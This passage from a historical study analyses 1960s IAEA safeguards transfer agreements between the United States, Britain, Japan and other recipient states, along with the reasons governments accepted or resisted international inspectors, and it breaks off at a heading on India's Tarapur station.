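The agency may check Japan's calculation. Inspectors cannot directly measure the plutonium inside spent fuel, so both sides estimate it from how the reactor has run. If the agency arrives at 4.5 kilograms, the parties must agree on a correction. The 1963 agreement had no rule for which figure applied in the meantime.

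If Japan later used the plutonium as fuel in another reactor, any new plutonium this produced would probably have stayed off the inventory and under American inspection. Section 8 by itself would have covered the new plutonium, because it applied to anything Japan made with a listed item. But Section 1 limited the inventory to items for which the IAEA had procedures, and the agency's 1961 rules covered only the first generation of produced material. Continued American inspection would have made this gap in the rules less serious.

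Now suppose that after two years Japan sends the spent fuel back to the United States, with about 16 kilograms of plutonium in it. The agreement treats the contents of each fuel rod in two different ways:

- Section 9 governs the remaining uranium. The two governments jointly notify the agency of its return, and it leaves the inventory when the United States confirms receipt.
- Sections 6 and 7 govern the plutonium. The governments notify the agency of the transfer, and the plutonium stays on the inventory as material in American hands. The American pledge in Section 2 now applies to it.

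The uranium and plutonium remain in the same rods until a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and separates them.

### Substituting equivalent material

Few American plants were open to IAEA inspectors, and a reprocessing plant might handle Japanese fuel along with fuel from elsewhere. If the plutonium had stayed under safeguards throughout, the inspectors would have had to follow it into the plant. Under Section 11, the IAEA would instead suspend safeguards on material sent for processing, reprocessing or testing if one of the parties put at least an equal amount of other material under safeguards, allowing for processing losses.

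In the example, the United States could put 16 kilograms of its own plutonium under IAEA safeguards at a laboratory and send the Japanese plutonium to a plant that inspectors never entered. In Section 15, the parties agreed in advance that the agency would give any approval this needed, and that inspectors in the United States would need access only to the places where the substitute material was. Under Section 12, safeguards on the Japanese plutonium stayed suspended as long as the substitute remained under safeguards. No substitute was needed for the first kilogram.

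The reasoning was that one kilogram of plutonium can replace another, so if the United States put as much under safeguards as it took out, it had no more plutonium available for weapons than before. As written, Section 11 suspended only the safeguards, so the United States was still bound by its pledge not to use the Japanese plutonium for military purposes. But IAEA inspectors could no longer check whether it kept that pledge.

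The 1963 wording required only "an amount of nuclear material at least equal" to the amount being replaced. It did not require plutonium to be replaced with plutonium, or the substitute to be of similar quality. The revised system, printed in the IAEA's *Safeguards* (1965), generally required the same element, with at least the same weight of fissionable isotopes and a similar or higher concentration of them. It made an exception for plutonium in spent fuel on its way to reprocessing. For up to six months, a state could substitute uranium enriched to at least 90 per cent, if the uranium-235 in it weighed as much as the plutonium.

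### Costs, disputes and new rules

Section 19 made the IAEA pay all expenses it and its inspectors incurred. Under the agency's Inspectors Document, a host government had to provide equipment, lodging and transport where inspectors needed them, for reasonable compensation if the two sides agreed on it. The 1963 agreement made clear that neither Japan nor the United States would have to pay these costs.

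Section 20 sent unresolved disputes to binding arbitration. If only two of the parties were involved, each appointed one arbitrator, and those two chose a third to chair the tribunal. If all three were involved, each appointed one, and those three had to agree unanimously on a chairman and a fifth member, so Japan and the United States could not outvote the agency on those two seats. If a party failed to appoint its arbitrator within thirty days, another party could ask the President of the International Court of Justice to do it.

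Arbitration could not delay the Board's most important decisions. If the Board found that a state had broken the agreement or that the agency could not apply safeguards, Section 21 allowed the Board to put its decision into effect at once, even while the dispute was unresolved. The tribunal could not issue interim orders on these matters.

Under Section 22, changes to the IAEA's safeguards system or to its rules on choosing and admitting inspectors would apply to the agreement only if the parties agreed. Japan could therefore accept inspection in 1963 without worrying that a later Board vote would impose stricter rules on it.

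Because of this protection, the agreement could also fall behind the agency's system. Neither the extension to large reactors in 1964 nor INFCIRC/66 in 1965 applied automatically to American supplies in Japan.

### The agreements of 1967 and 1968

The 1963 agreement ran for four years. *Atomic energy, application of safeguards by IAEA to United States, Japan*, an entry in the *Monthly Catalog* of US government publications, records a protocol that extended it on 2 November 1967. By then Japan and the United States were about to replace the underlying 1958 agreement.

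The United States and Japan signed the new bilateral agreement on 26 February 1968. It was to bring American light-water reactors to Japan, including those at the Fukushima Daiichi power station, according to *The Chinese Nuclear Test and 'Atoms for Peace' as a Measure* (2014). These reactors were far above the 100-megawatt limit in the 1961 rules, so the two governments needed a transfer agreement based on the newer rules. They signed it with the IAEA on 10 July 1968. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's bilingual text shows that the transfer agreement carried over the existing inventories, so safeguards continued without a break.

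American officials spoke of Britain's transfer as already done in 1965. The Board approved the request on 17 June that year, but the parties did not sign until 26 September 1967. The *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan* (1967, "The World and Japan" Database) had much the same structure as the American agreement of 1963 but used INFCIRC/66. It lasted barely a year. Britain and Japan replaced their own 1958 agreement in October 1968 and signed a new transfer agreement on 15 October (*Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan*, 1968, "The World and Japan" Database).

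The table compares the two agreements of 1968 with the original.

| Subject | US–Japan, 1963 | US–Japan, 1968 | UK–Japan, 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA rules | INFCIRC/26 | INFCIRC/66, with the additions for reprocessing and fuel plants | The same |
| Inventory | One, with four categories | One for each government, with three categories | One for each government, with three parts |
| No reply from the IAEA after thirty days | The item goes on the inventory | No automatic listing; the IAEA must reply | The same |
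| Disagreement over the amount of plutonium produced | The parties must agree | The IAEA's figure applies until they agree | The same |
| What the supplier's pledge covers | Fissionable material produced in Japan and sent to the United States | The same, and fissionable material later made with it | Safeguarded items sent from Japan to Britain, and fissionable material made with them |
| Cost | The IAEA pays its own expenses | The same | The same, except for costs caused by a breach |
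| Changes in IAEA rules | Apply if the parties agree | Apply if both governments ask | The same |

Both 1968 agreements gave the IAEA more control over which items it accepted. Under the 1963 agreement and the British one of 1967, it accepted an item if it did not object. The 1968 agreements required it to tell both governments either that the item was on the inventory or that it could not apply safeguards to it. It could also say when, or on what conditions, it could apply them.

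A similar change applied to plants. In 1963, a Japanese plant came under safeguards simply by using listed material, so the IAEA might have become responsible for one it was not ready to inspect. From 1968, a government had to notify the agency and get its agreement before moving listed material into a major nuclear plant that the agency had not yet accepted.

The IAEA also gained a say over transfers of listed items to a third country. The 1963 agreement allowed such a transfer under another inspection system if Japan and the United States found that system acceptable. The 1968 agreement allowed it only if the IAEA accepted the system.

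Each new inventory had a separate category for nuclear material that was exempt from safeguards or for which safeguards were temporarily suspended. This showed officials how much of the exemption a country had already used, and which material should return to safeguards when a suspension ended.

The rule on disputed plutonium figures filled the gap in Section 8. The United States was asking Japan to accept a rule that it had already accepted in 1964 for Yankee, one of its own power stations.

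The main difference between the two 1968 agreements came from the direction of trade. The American one was written on the assumption that the United States supplied Japan, and the American inventory began only with fissionable material that Japan sent back. The British one covered safeguarded equipment, plants and materials moving in either direction, and each government made the same pledge about what it received. Britain and Japan also promised to use listed items "only for peaceful purposes", while the American agreement kept the older ban on furthering a military purpose. Inspectors would have done much the same work under either wording, because both agreements used the same procedures.

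### How two suppliers came to share one inspector

The parties standardised the agreements largely by having each one refer to numbered IAEA documents for the inspection procedures instead of spelling them out. Those documents set the records a plant had to keep, the reports a government had to send and the number of visits it had to accept. The negotiators had to settle only matters such as what went on the inventory, how governments reported deliveries and how long the agreement lasted, and even for these they reused much of the wording of earlier agreements.

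The benefit is clearest when supplies from two countries were used together. If Japan put American uranium into a British-supplied reactor, the inventory under the British transfer agreement would list the reactor in its own right, and the uranium while it was inside. The inventory under the American agreement would list the uranium in its own right, and the reactor while it held the uranium. Both inventories would list the plutonium produced.

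The same IAEA procedures applied to both inventories, so one inspector could check the plant's records and fuel once and use the results for both agreements. Other suppliers, such as Canada, could join without sending their own inspectors.

From September 1967 the IAEA was to inspect British supplies in Japan under INFCIRC/66, but the American agreement was still based on INFCIRC/26. If Japan and the United States had not asked to switch to INFCIRC/66, inspectors would have had to apply two versions of the rules in Japan until July 1968.

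The suppliers also kept their separate legal positions. The IAEA had to keep an inventory under each agreement, even when both inventories listed the same plutonium. To send that plutonium to a third country, Japan would have had to notify the agency jointly with the United States under one agreement and with the United Kingdom under the other.

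## What the United States kept in reserve

Under Section 5 of the 1963 agreement with Japan, an item's place on the IAEA's inventory also determined whether American inspectors could still visit it (text from "The World and Japan" Database).

The United States agreed that its rights under Article IX of the 1958 bilateral agreement "will be suspended" for equipment, devices and materials while they were on the list. If an item left the list, or the transfer agreement ended, those rights applied again without any new negotiation.

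The 1965 bilateral agreements with Israel, South Korea and Brazil, which the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy printed with its hearings, used different wording. They allowed a transfer agreement to suspend American safeguard rights "during the time and to the extent that the Agency's safeguards apply", so the suspension could be partial. For example, under the IAEA's 1965 rules, Israel could ask the agency to exempt a small amount of its American uranium from safeguards. The United States would presumably have kept its own inspection rights over that uranium.

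### When American rights revived

The table shows what would have happened to American inspection rights in Japan under the 1963 agreement.

| Event | Effect on American rights |
|---|---|
| The IAEA declines a new item within thirty days | The rights continue, because the item never goes on the list |
| Japan returns an item to the United States | The item leaves the list, and nothing remains in Japan to inspect |
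| Japan sends an item to a third country with American consent | The same, but the item must be under IAEA or comparable safeguards there |
| The Board finds that the IAEA cannot inspect a listed item | The text is unclear, but American officials assumed that the rights would revive |
| The four-year term ends without an extension | The rights revive at once |
| Any of the three parties gives notice to end the agreement | The rights revive six months later |

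Sections 5 and 14 left one case unclear. If the Board found after a breach that the IAEA could not inspect an item, Section 14 suspended the agency's safeguards on it but did not remove it from the list. Read literally, Section 5 gave the United States no right to inspect an item while it was listed. A reactor could therefore have stayed on the list without either the IAEA or the United States having the right to inspect it.

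The negotiators probably did not intend this gap. Charles Thomas of the State Department told the committee in July 1965 that American safeguards were suspended "during the term that the IAEA is applying its safeguards". The 1965 formula matched his description and closed the gap.

Representative Craig Hosmer of California asked Thomas who would decide that the IAEA was doing its job inadequately. Thomas replied that the Board could tell the United States the agency was unable to apply safeguards. Hosmer then asked what would happen if the United States got its information elsewhere and did not like what the IAEA was doing. Thomas said the United States, as a powerful member of the Board, would either get the problem corrected or end the agreement on six months' notice.

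U.S. inspectors could not return to listed plants until six months after the United States gave notice, unless all three parties agreed to an earlier date. That was a long time to wait in an emergency. Notice also ended the whole agreement, so the United States could not use it to take back inspection of a single suspicious reactor and leave the rest to the IAEA.

Japan could also give notice, but American inspectors would then have replaced the IAEA's for as long as the 1958 agreement was in force. Japan would also have lost the agency's limits on routine visits, since Article IX set none. The IAEA's 1965 rules, in a copy from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), allowed governments to include suitable parts of them in bilateral agreements, but Japan and the United States would both have had to agree to that.

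### What the Board could do about a breach

Section 14 of the 1963 agreement set out the response to a breach:

1. The Board determined that a state had broken the agreement and called on it to put matters right at once.
2. If the state did not do so within a reasonable time, and the Board determined that the IAEA could not apply safeguards to certain items, the agency's safeguards on them and its duty to apply them were suspended. They resumed when the Board found that the agency could do the work again.
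3. If the state did not put matters right and the Board determined that it was using safeguarded items for a military purpose, the Board reported this to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.
4. In a case of military use, the Board could also order cuts in assistance, call on the supplier to ask for its goods back, or do both.
5. The IAEA could suspend the state's rights as a member.

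If a government had shut out inspectors without leaving evidence of military use, the second step would have applied. The penalty under Section 14 would have been an end to IAEA inspections, although the agency's Statute still required the Board to report the breach. American rights mattered most in this case, because the United States could have tried to send its own inspectors once the IAEA withdrew. The government might well have refused them too, but it would then have been breaking its agreement with its fuel supplier.

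Thomas made the IAEA's powers sound stronger than they were. He told the committee that if a state did not correct a violation, the agency would "have the material removed". Under Section 14, the Board could only "call for the supplying State to call for the return" of what it had supplied. The United States would then have had to ask Japan to return the material. Stieff Research and Development's *The International Atomic Energy Agency and International Safeguards*, a paper written after India's 1974 nuclear test, points out that the IAEA has no police powers. It says that stronger sanctions are obviously needed, at least from supplier states.

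The United States had also limited its own power to demand its supplies back. Article IX contained both its inspection rights and its right to recover supplies after a breach, and Section 5 suspended the Article IX rights without an exception for recovery. On that wording, the United States could not decide by itself that Japan had misused a listed item and demand it back under Article IX. It had to wait for the Board to act or for the transfer agreement to end.

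The Board judged whether there had been a breach and the supplier dealt with the goods, which was close to the division of labour that suppliers had discussed in London in 1959. The United States could still impose one quicker sanction, withholding further fuel, because nothing in Sections 5 or 14 obliged it to send more.

### If no transfer agreement followed

The agreements with Israel, South Korea and Brazil also let either government end the bilateral agreement by notifying the other if the two governments and the IAEA could not agree on a transfer. If the United States asked, the recipient then had to return all the special nuclear material it had received under the agreement, in practice mainly enriched uranium. The United States would pay for it at the AEC's current domestic prices.

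This was milder than the remedy for a breach. Under Brazil's agreement, a breach allowed the United States to demand reactors, other equipment and locally produced plutonium as well, and the text did not promise payment. A failed negotiation put only the supplied material at risk, but losing it would have left a country with a single research reactor with no fuel to run it.

The clause set no deadline for the talks, so a government could delay for as long as Washington tolerated it. The Turkish amendment of 1965, by contrast, extended the agreement by only one year, to 9 June 1966, and required Turkey to say by 31 January whether it accepted the transfer terms. In a separate note, the United States warned that it would not extend the agreement again without a transfer. When Senator Gore asked whether Turkey would have to return its nuclear material if the agreement expired, AEC officials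 said it would.

Leasing gave the United States another way to recover fuel. Brazil leased the enriched uranium in its research reactor from the AEC, paying a use charge of 4.75 per cent plus the cost of whatever it consumed. When the agreement expired, Brazil had to deliver the fuel to an American site at its own expense. The new agreements with Brazil and South Korea replaced the word "lease" with "transfer" so that the AEC could sell fuel if its policy changed. After a sale, the United States could no longer have reclaimed the fuel as its owner, which made the clause on failed negotiations more important.

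### Duties after an agreement expired

All these fallback rights depended on a bilateral agreement that might expire. Brazil's agreement was due to expire on 2 August 1965, before the Brazilian congress could approve the replacement. John Conway, the committee's executive director, pointed out that Brazil would still hold American fuel after the agreement requiring its return had ended. He doubted that an exchange of notes could legally fill the gap.

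Joseph Hennessey, the AEC's general counsel, answered that fuel might still be in the reactor, and highly radioactive, on an agreement's last day, so Brazil needed a reasonable time to return it. He said the AEC had consistently held that safeguards continued after an agreement expired, and that he knew of no country that had questioned this. His answer relied more on past practice than on any clause he could cite. The advantage of the AEC's position was that a country could not free American uranium from inspection simply by letting its agreement expire.

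Brazil accepted this view in a note of 27 July. It recognised "the continuing effect of the safeguards and guarantees provisions" of the old agreement, and promised to hold American materials and equipment on the old terms until the new agreement came into force. The State Department acknowledged the note on 5 August, three days after the old agreement expired.

The notes did not cover what would happen if the Brazilian congress rejected the new agreement. John Hall, an AEC official, told Conway that the United States could recover its material through "normal diplomatic action". The notes also preserved only the limited safeguards of the 1955 agreement, because the broader ones were in the new agreement, which Brazil had not yet approved.

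### What Washington no longer saw

Section 18 of the 1963 agreement barred the IAEA from giving information it obtained under the agreement to any state, or to anyone outside its staff, without the consent of the government concerned. A strict reading would bar the IAEA from sharing this information even with its own Board, whose members represent governments, although the Board still had to learn of any breach.

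The 1965 rules explicitly gave the Board and certain staff access to the findings they needed, and allowed publication in two cases:

- The Board could decide to publish summary lists of safeguarded items.
- The agency could publish anything else only if the Board decided to and every state directly concerned agreed.

Thomas told the committee that staff took an oath to observe certain standards of conduct and could be dismissed for leaking information. An American inspector in Vienna therefore could not properly brief Washington. In any case, Stieff Research and Development counted only three Americans among the 43 inspectors in the agency's operations division in March 1976.

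The United States still had some information about its exports. It received the quarterly inventory for Japan and could request a copy between issues, so it knew the total plutonium Japan had declared. It no longer saw how inspectors had checked that total, or the small discrepancies they had found and Japan had explained.

American scientists still visited some of the reactors. Seaborg told the committee that visits to Israel's Nahal Soreq laboratory had let the AEC see the research there first-hand. Brookhaven National Laboratory worked closely with Turkey's reactor centre, and Argonne had a similar arrangement with South Korea. These contacts could show whether a reactor was being used for worthwhile civil research, but visiting scientists had no right to audit the fuel.

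The loss of information made the fallback rights harder to use. Before giving notice, the United States needed reason to think that IAEA inspection was failing, and the best evidence would often be in reports it could not read. Thomas said that Washington would "immediately become aware" of a problem through its seat on the Board. That was plausible for a reported violation, but much less so for careless or incomplete inspections that IAEA staff considered adequate.

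### Reassurance for Congress and the IAEA's independence

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy already supported the transfers, so the fallback rights were not needed to win its support. But because of those rights, members who worried about losing control could be told, as Hosmer was, that the United States could step back in. The Atomic Energy Act also required each recipient to guarantee that the safeguards in its bilateral agreement would be maintained. The arrangement fitted this requirement because it suspended those safeguards but left them in the text. Once a bilateral agreement provided for a transfer, the three parties could carry it out without amending that agreement again.

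There was also a case against the fallback rights, which no one made at the 1965 hearings. If the United States could end the IAEA's role whenever it disliked the results, a recipient might suspect the inspectors were working for Washington, and the Board might hesitate to clear a country the Americans distrusted.

Hosmer came close to this objection when he asked whether the IAEA would act as a principal, applying its own safeguards, or as an agent of the two governments. Thomas called the three parties equal partners but said he was not a lawyer. Myron Kratzer of the AEC said the agency was a principal because Brazil would promise peaceful use directly to the IAEA as well as to the United States, so a violation would break both promises.

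Kratzer's answer settled the legal form, but the United States could still use its power to give notice to put pressure on the inspectors. That power was a fairly weak threat to their independence, because using it meant waiting six months, giving up IAEA inspection of everything on the list and publicly abandoning a policy the United States had spent years promoting.

The objection is stronger when applied to sanctions. The Board could find that a country had misused American fuel, but it needed Washington's help to get the fuel back. An ally and an adversary might have faced very different consequences for the same breach. Removing the fallback rights would not have solved this, because the IAEA still could not have recovered the fuel on its own.

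### Suspension in later agreements

The 1968 transfer agreement between the United States, Japan and the IAEA linked its duration to that of the bilateral cooperation agreement. The 1963 transfer agreement had a fixed term and could have run out before the bilateral agreement did, which would have brought American inspectors back by default. According to a 1991 IAEA notice, the 1968 transfer agreement expired on 17 July 1988, when the 1968 cooperation agreement ended. A new cooperation agreement between the two governments followed.

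By the late 1970s, governments were also suspending safeguards under the transfer agreements. The IAEA document *The Text of the Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* lists a March 1978 protocol that suspended safeguards in Japan under the agreement with Britain. This was probably because the IAEA was starting to inspect Japan under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and separate inspections of British supplies would have duplicated that work. Because the agreement stayed in place, the parties could presumably resume the older safeguards if the treaty inspections ever stopped.

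## Why recipient states accepted or resisted IAEA inspectors

By April 1965, twenty governments had accepted IAEA safeguards on American supplies, twelve of them through trilateral agreements. Seaborg listed all twenty for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

| Position in April 1965 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Trilateral agreement concluded | Argentina, Austria, Greece, Iran, Japan, Norway, the Philippines, Portugal, South Africa, South Vietnam, Taiwan, Thailand |
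| American supplies received through IAEA projects | Congo, Finland, Mexico, Pakistan, Yugoslavia |
| IAEA safeguards accepted, transfer not complete | Brazil, India, Israel |

The pace had picked up in 1964, when six countries amended their agreements with the United States to allow a transfer. In July 1965 Smyth said that Spain, Sweden and Switzerland would follow. Their transfers would cover power reactors that they had not yet built.

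Most of the twelve had little for an inspector to see. Smyth told the committee that nearly all the bilateral arrangements had involved research reactors or very small reactors, so a government typically faced only a visit or two a year. Many of the twelve depended on the United States for defense as well as uranium. Norway, Greece and Portugal belonged to NATO, and Japan, the Philippines, Taiwan, Thailand and South Vietnam relied on American military protection. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence of how they felt about IAEA inspection.

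### What recipients gained

Fuel was the most immediate benefit. When AEC officials visited São Paulo in the spring of 1965, the operators of its research reactor were using it sparingly to make the core last until they could order a new one. The reactor was Brazil's only source of short-lived isotopes for medical research. The United States would supply the new core only under a new agreement that transferred inspection rights to the IAEA. Brazil could have refused, but its main research reactor would eventually have stopped.

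Recipients also needed help using what they had bought. The United States had given Turkey a grant towards its reactor, which ran far below capacity until scientists from Brookhaven began suggesting research for it. Myron Kratzer of the AEC thought South Korea's reactor would also have been underused without American support. South Korea relied on American aid for conventional power too. Since about 1962 the United States had financed two power stations there for about $33.7 million. Nobody at the hearings linked this aid to inspection, but it gave the South Korean government another reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

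A government that accepted IAEA inspectors could also get a longer agreement. The committee considered the South Korean and Turkish amendments on the same afternoon in June 1965. South Korea, which had agreed to a transfer, received a ten-year extension eight months before its old agreement was due to expire. Turkey received a one-year extension because it had not yet decided.

In principle, recipients also gained an inspector who did not work for their supplier. But some governments preferred American inspectors. India accepted American inspection while it was still resisting the IAEA's, and Indonesia welcomed AEC inspectors even though it had opposed the IAEA's rules in Vienna. American inspectors answered to a government that recipients already dealt with, while IAEA inspectors answered to a Board on which other countries, some of them unfriendly, had seats.

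### Israel's ten-year renewal

Israel and the United States signed their agreement in July 1955 for five years and then extended it for short periods. In 1964 it expired before a new extension was ready, and a small amount of uranium went to Israel by mistake during the gap. On 19 August the two governments signed an extension of only nine months, to 11 April 1965.

Under the plan they made that summer, Israel would then let the agreement lapse and buy its enriched uranium through the IAEA. The agency would also take over safeguards on the research reactor at Nahal Soreq and the fuel already there. In December Israel told Washington that it wanted to keep buying directly from the United States but would still accept IAEA safeguards. Seaborg said only that Israel had decided direct supply would be to its advantage. One reason may have been the red tape of buying through the agency, which Smyth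 had commented on.

American policy let the recipient choose its supply route, so the State Department and the AEC saw no reason to refuse. But they had told Congress to expect the other plan, and they consulted the committee's staff on 13 March 1965 before agreeing to the change. The new amendment, signed on 2 April, extended the agreement by ten years. Gorove lists Israel among the countries that later concluded a trilateral agreement.

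Representative Price asked why Israel was getting a ten-year extension when the United States had previously kept extensions to two or three years. Seaborg told the committee that during the shorter renewals "we were trying to convince the country involved" to let the IAEA inspect. Once Israel agreed, he saw no reason to keep the period short and thought a longer one was more efficient.

Seaborg's frank account of how short renewals worked fits the 1962 renewal better than the nine-month extension. The AEC told Congress that Israel itself had asked for such a short term because it planned to leave the bilateral agreement. By then Israel had also accepted IAEA inspection, which was part of both the original plan and the revised one, since the reversal of December 1964 changed only who would sell Israel its fuel.

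Israeli newspapers had reported that the United States pressed Israel into accepting IAEA inspectors. When Price asked about this, Charles Thomas of the State Department replied that pressure was "a difficult word to define" and that American negotiators had made "a very firm case". Israel also had more at stake than fuel for a 5-megawatt research reactor. It was sharing the cost of a $340,000 study with the United States on a reactor that would produce both electricity and fresh water. James Ramey, an AEC commissioner, said there had been no question about applying IAEA safeguards to that reactor if it were built.

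The transfer gave the IAEA no access to Israel's larger reactor in the Negev desert, which was outside the American agreement.

### Short extensions for Turkey and Brazil

Turkey faced the question of whether to accept IAEA inspectors later than most countries, because its agreement with the United States did not come up for renewal until June 1965. That agreement was the first signed under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and it ran for ten years, while other countries' research agreements usually ran for five.

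Turkey asked for the one-year extension that followed, because its constitution required parliament to consider the matter. The United States warned in writing that it would not extend the agreement again without a transfer. Thomas told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that American officials had discussed the warning with the Turkish government before delivering it, and that the Turks had called it acceptable. The warning still meant that the reactor could lose its fuel if parliament rejected the transfer.

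Brazil had received a one-year extension in 1964 on the understanding that it would complete a transfer by 2 August 1965. It missed the date partly because it chose to wait for the IAEA to finish revising its safeguards rules. The State Department thought it simplest to sign a trilateral agreement under the old rules and replace it later. The AEC relaxed the deadline, noting that Brazil was among the countries that had cared most about simplifying and improving the system.

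Representative Hosmer asked whether the Brazilians were afraid the United States would be too tough. John Hall of the AEC said they were not, and Kratzer said the United States was having no trouble getting them to agree to IAEA safeguards. The inspection table supports their answers. The new agreement allowed highly enriched fuel for reactors that could run on a load of up to 8 kilograms of uranium-235. At 93 per cent enrichment, a full load counts as about 7.4 effective kilograms, which allowed two routine inspections a year under either set of rules. Waiting gave Brazil a clearer text but would not have reduced the number of inspections.

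### The objections and the American replies

Governments that hesitated to accept IAEA inspectors, including Israel's, often worried about who the inspectors would be. By July 1965 the agency had fourteen: two each from the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain, and one each from Argentina, Australia, Burma, Hungary, Japan, Pakistan, Sweden and Yugoslavia. None came from an Arab country, but Israel had no guarantee that this would last.

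Smyth acknowledged that many countries would rather not have to use their right to refuse an inspector. The IAEA avoided this embarrassment reasonably well by sounding out governments privately. But this approach depended on tactful staff, which might not reassure a government that distrusted the whole agency.

Some governments also worried about commercial secrets. The IAEA restricted what its inspectors could pass on, and the AEC staff argued in their paper for the committee that once a manufacturer had sold a reactor, especially abroad, it had to assume that anything a visitor could learn by looking at it was already public. This is convincing for a standard American research reactor in Turkey or South Korea, but much less so for a fuel factory or a reactor that a country had designed itself, where the valuable knowledge might lie in a process that no customer had seen. Few of the first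 recipients had such plants, so the argument was enough for them, but industrial countries had more to protect.

The United States also used the Yankee power station to reassure companies. William Webster, who represented Yankee in the project, had suggested that the IAEA make unannounced inspections. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, was planning a meeting at the plant for August 1965, where other companies could ask the managers whether the inspections had caused problems.

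A country with an American agreement could not easily object to a transfer on grounds of national sovereignty, because it had already given foreign officials the right to enter its reactors. The transfer mainly changed which officials came. But an international inspectorate could raise constitutional questions at home, as it did in Turkey, so a minister who was content to have IAEA inspectors might still have had to defend them in public.

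Smyth thought this resistance was fading. In July 1965 he told the committee that the Board of Governors now seldom discussed many of the objections members had raised a year or two earlier. He attributed the change to familiarity with the system and to the American decision to open a large reactor to IAEA inspectors. Smyth had promoted safeguards for years and was not a neutral observer, but opposition had also declined in the votes in Vienna.

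The complaint about discrimination was the hardest to answer. In a speech that June, Senator Gore said some nations saw IAEA inspection as "a symbol of second-class citizenship in the nuclear world". The United States could point to its own reactors that were open to inspection and to Britain's offer of Bradwell. It had also suggested that the Soviet Union open a reactor, but the Soviet Union declined. Smyth said Soviet officials had told him only that this would be very difficult.

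American supply policy strengthened the complaint. Kratzer told the committee that the AEC had agreed to provide uranium enriched above 90 per cent to Canada, France, Iran, Britain and Euratom. Of these, only Iran appeared on Seaborg's list of partners that had accepted IAEA safeguards on American supplies. Yet South Korea had to accept IAEA inspectors for a research reactor that ran on 20 per cent fuel. Several committee members saw the inconsistency, and when the agreement with Britain came up for renewal in 1965, they asked officials to discuss applying IAEA safeguards to it, as the United States was doing with other countries.

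### Japan, South Africa and Indonesia

Japan proposed a transfer to the IAEA in 1958, before the agency had any general inspection rules, and was the first country to complete one. It did not need to be persuaded with short renewals. American officials did not explain Japan's reasons to Congress, but one was probably to avoid separate inspections by the United States, Britain and Canada, which all supplied it.

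Japan also treated the agency as one it had a stake in. One of the fourteen inspectors was Japanese. In 1965 Tokyo was to host the first General Conference held outside Vienna, and the Japanese government was paying the extra costs. But Japan's support had limits, as its later objections to the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed.

South Africa mined and sold large quantities of natural uranium, and it had opposed safeguards on natural uranium exports. Yet it voted for the IAEA's rules in 1960 and was one of the first twelve countries to transfer inspections to the agency. These positions are compatible if South Africa was mainly protecting its sales. Inspectors at a reactor with American fuel would burden it very little, whereas conditions on its own uranium might drive customers to another supplier. The trilateral agreements did not cover its uranium exports. This explanation is an inference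 from South Africa's trade, because the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy heard the country mentioned only in lists of successful transfers.

Indonesia wanted much less from the United States. Its reactor was very small, and its relations with Washington were close to collapse. The United States could insist on a transfer only if Indonesia wanted to renew its agreement. Otherwise, the United States could demand its uranium back but could not put IAEA inspectors in the reactor.

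The three cases suggest that a government's plans mattered more than its general opinion of the IAEA. Japan expected to be importing large reactors for years. South Africa could accept IAEA inspectors at home without restricting its exports. Indonesia had no comparable reason to make a new commitment, and a threat to end the agreement would have had little force.

### Why Euratom kept its own inspectors

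None of Euratom's six members was on Seaborg's list. When Price asked whether the United States had encouraged Euratom to accept international inspection, Thomas talked only about keeping the two systems compatible and did not say the United States was seeking a transfer.

Timing explains part of this. American and Euratom negotiators settled their terms in 1958, almost three years before the IAEA adopted its first inspection rules, so the United States had no working international system to offer Euratom. Sterling Cole, then the IAEA's Director General, wrote to Eisenhower that May, during the negotiations, but they ended with Euratom inspecting its own members.

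Euratom could also argue that it already provided the international inspection that the transfers were meant to achieve. Its inspectors worked under common rules in six countries, so American officials did not have to choose between their own inspectors and none. But Euratom's members controlled the organisation that inspected them, so countries outside Western Europe had less reason to trust the results. The Soviet Union did not trust Euratom's inspections of West Germany.

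Politics and bargaining power probably mattered at least as much. The United States wanted European integration to succeed, and replacing Euratom's inspectors would have weakened one of its new institutions. Euratom's six members also negotiated together and offered American companies a large market for power reactors, so losing them as customers would have damaged both US foreign policy and reactor exports. Turkey and Israel each negotiated alone over a single research reactor, and losing either would have mattered much less to the United States.

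The exception made the policy harder to defend elsewhere. If West Germany could use American fuel under inspection by its neighbours, an Indian or Brazilian official could fairly ask why regional inspection was not good enough for everyone. The reason was partly that most other regions had no such system, and partly that most other recipients could not insist on one.

### Consent and dependence

The Kennedy administration had chosen to persuade recipients instead of forcing them, but because the United States supplied their fuel, its persuasion always carried some threat. Price told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the whole world knew the United States sponsored safeguards and, "as a matter of fact", insisted on them. By 1965 a recipient that wanted to keep its American agreement had little say over whether the IAEA would inspect.

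Recipient states had more say over how and when they accepted IAEA inspectors than over whether they did. Israel chose its supply route, Turkey got time for its parliament to act, and Brazil waited for rules it had helped to change. These concessions probably made acceptance easier to defend at home, but they did not include permission to keep American inspectors indefinitely.

A country whose reactor needed enriched uranium could do little to avoid inspections by switching suppliers. American fuel bought through the IAEA was subject to the agency's inspections, and other Western suppliers were discussing similar conditions. A government whose reactor ran on natural uranium had more choice, because more countries could supply the fuel and some were reluctant to attach conditions.

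Dependence alone does not explain the pattern. Turkey relied on the United States for its defence as well as its fuel, yet it took longer to accept inspectors than Norway or Greece did. Japan volunteered years before anyone pressed it. Dependence best explains why governments with doubts did not refuse, and why most transfers came when an agreement needed renewal or amendment. It does not establish what those governments would have done with a large power programme and another seller. India came closer to that position than any of the first twelve.

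## Tarapur and the delayed transfer in India

India voted against the IAEA's first inspection rules in 1960, and three years later it agreed to buy a nuclear power station from the United States. The station, at Tarapur on the coast north of Bombay, was to have two boiling-water reactors with a combined output of about 380 megawatts of electricity. If the reactors turned a third of their heat into electricity and made plutonium at Yankee's rate, they would produce about 190 kilograms a year. That is far more than any research reactor on the early list of transfers could make, so it mattered a great deal who would inspect the station.

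### A station that could run only on American fuel

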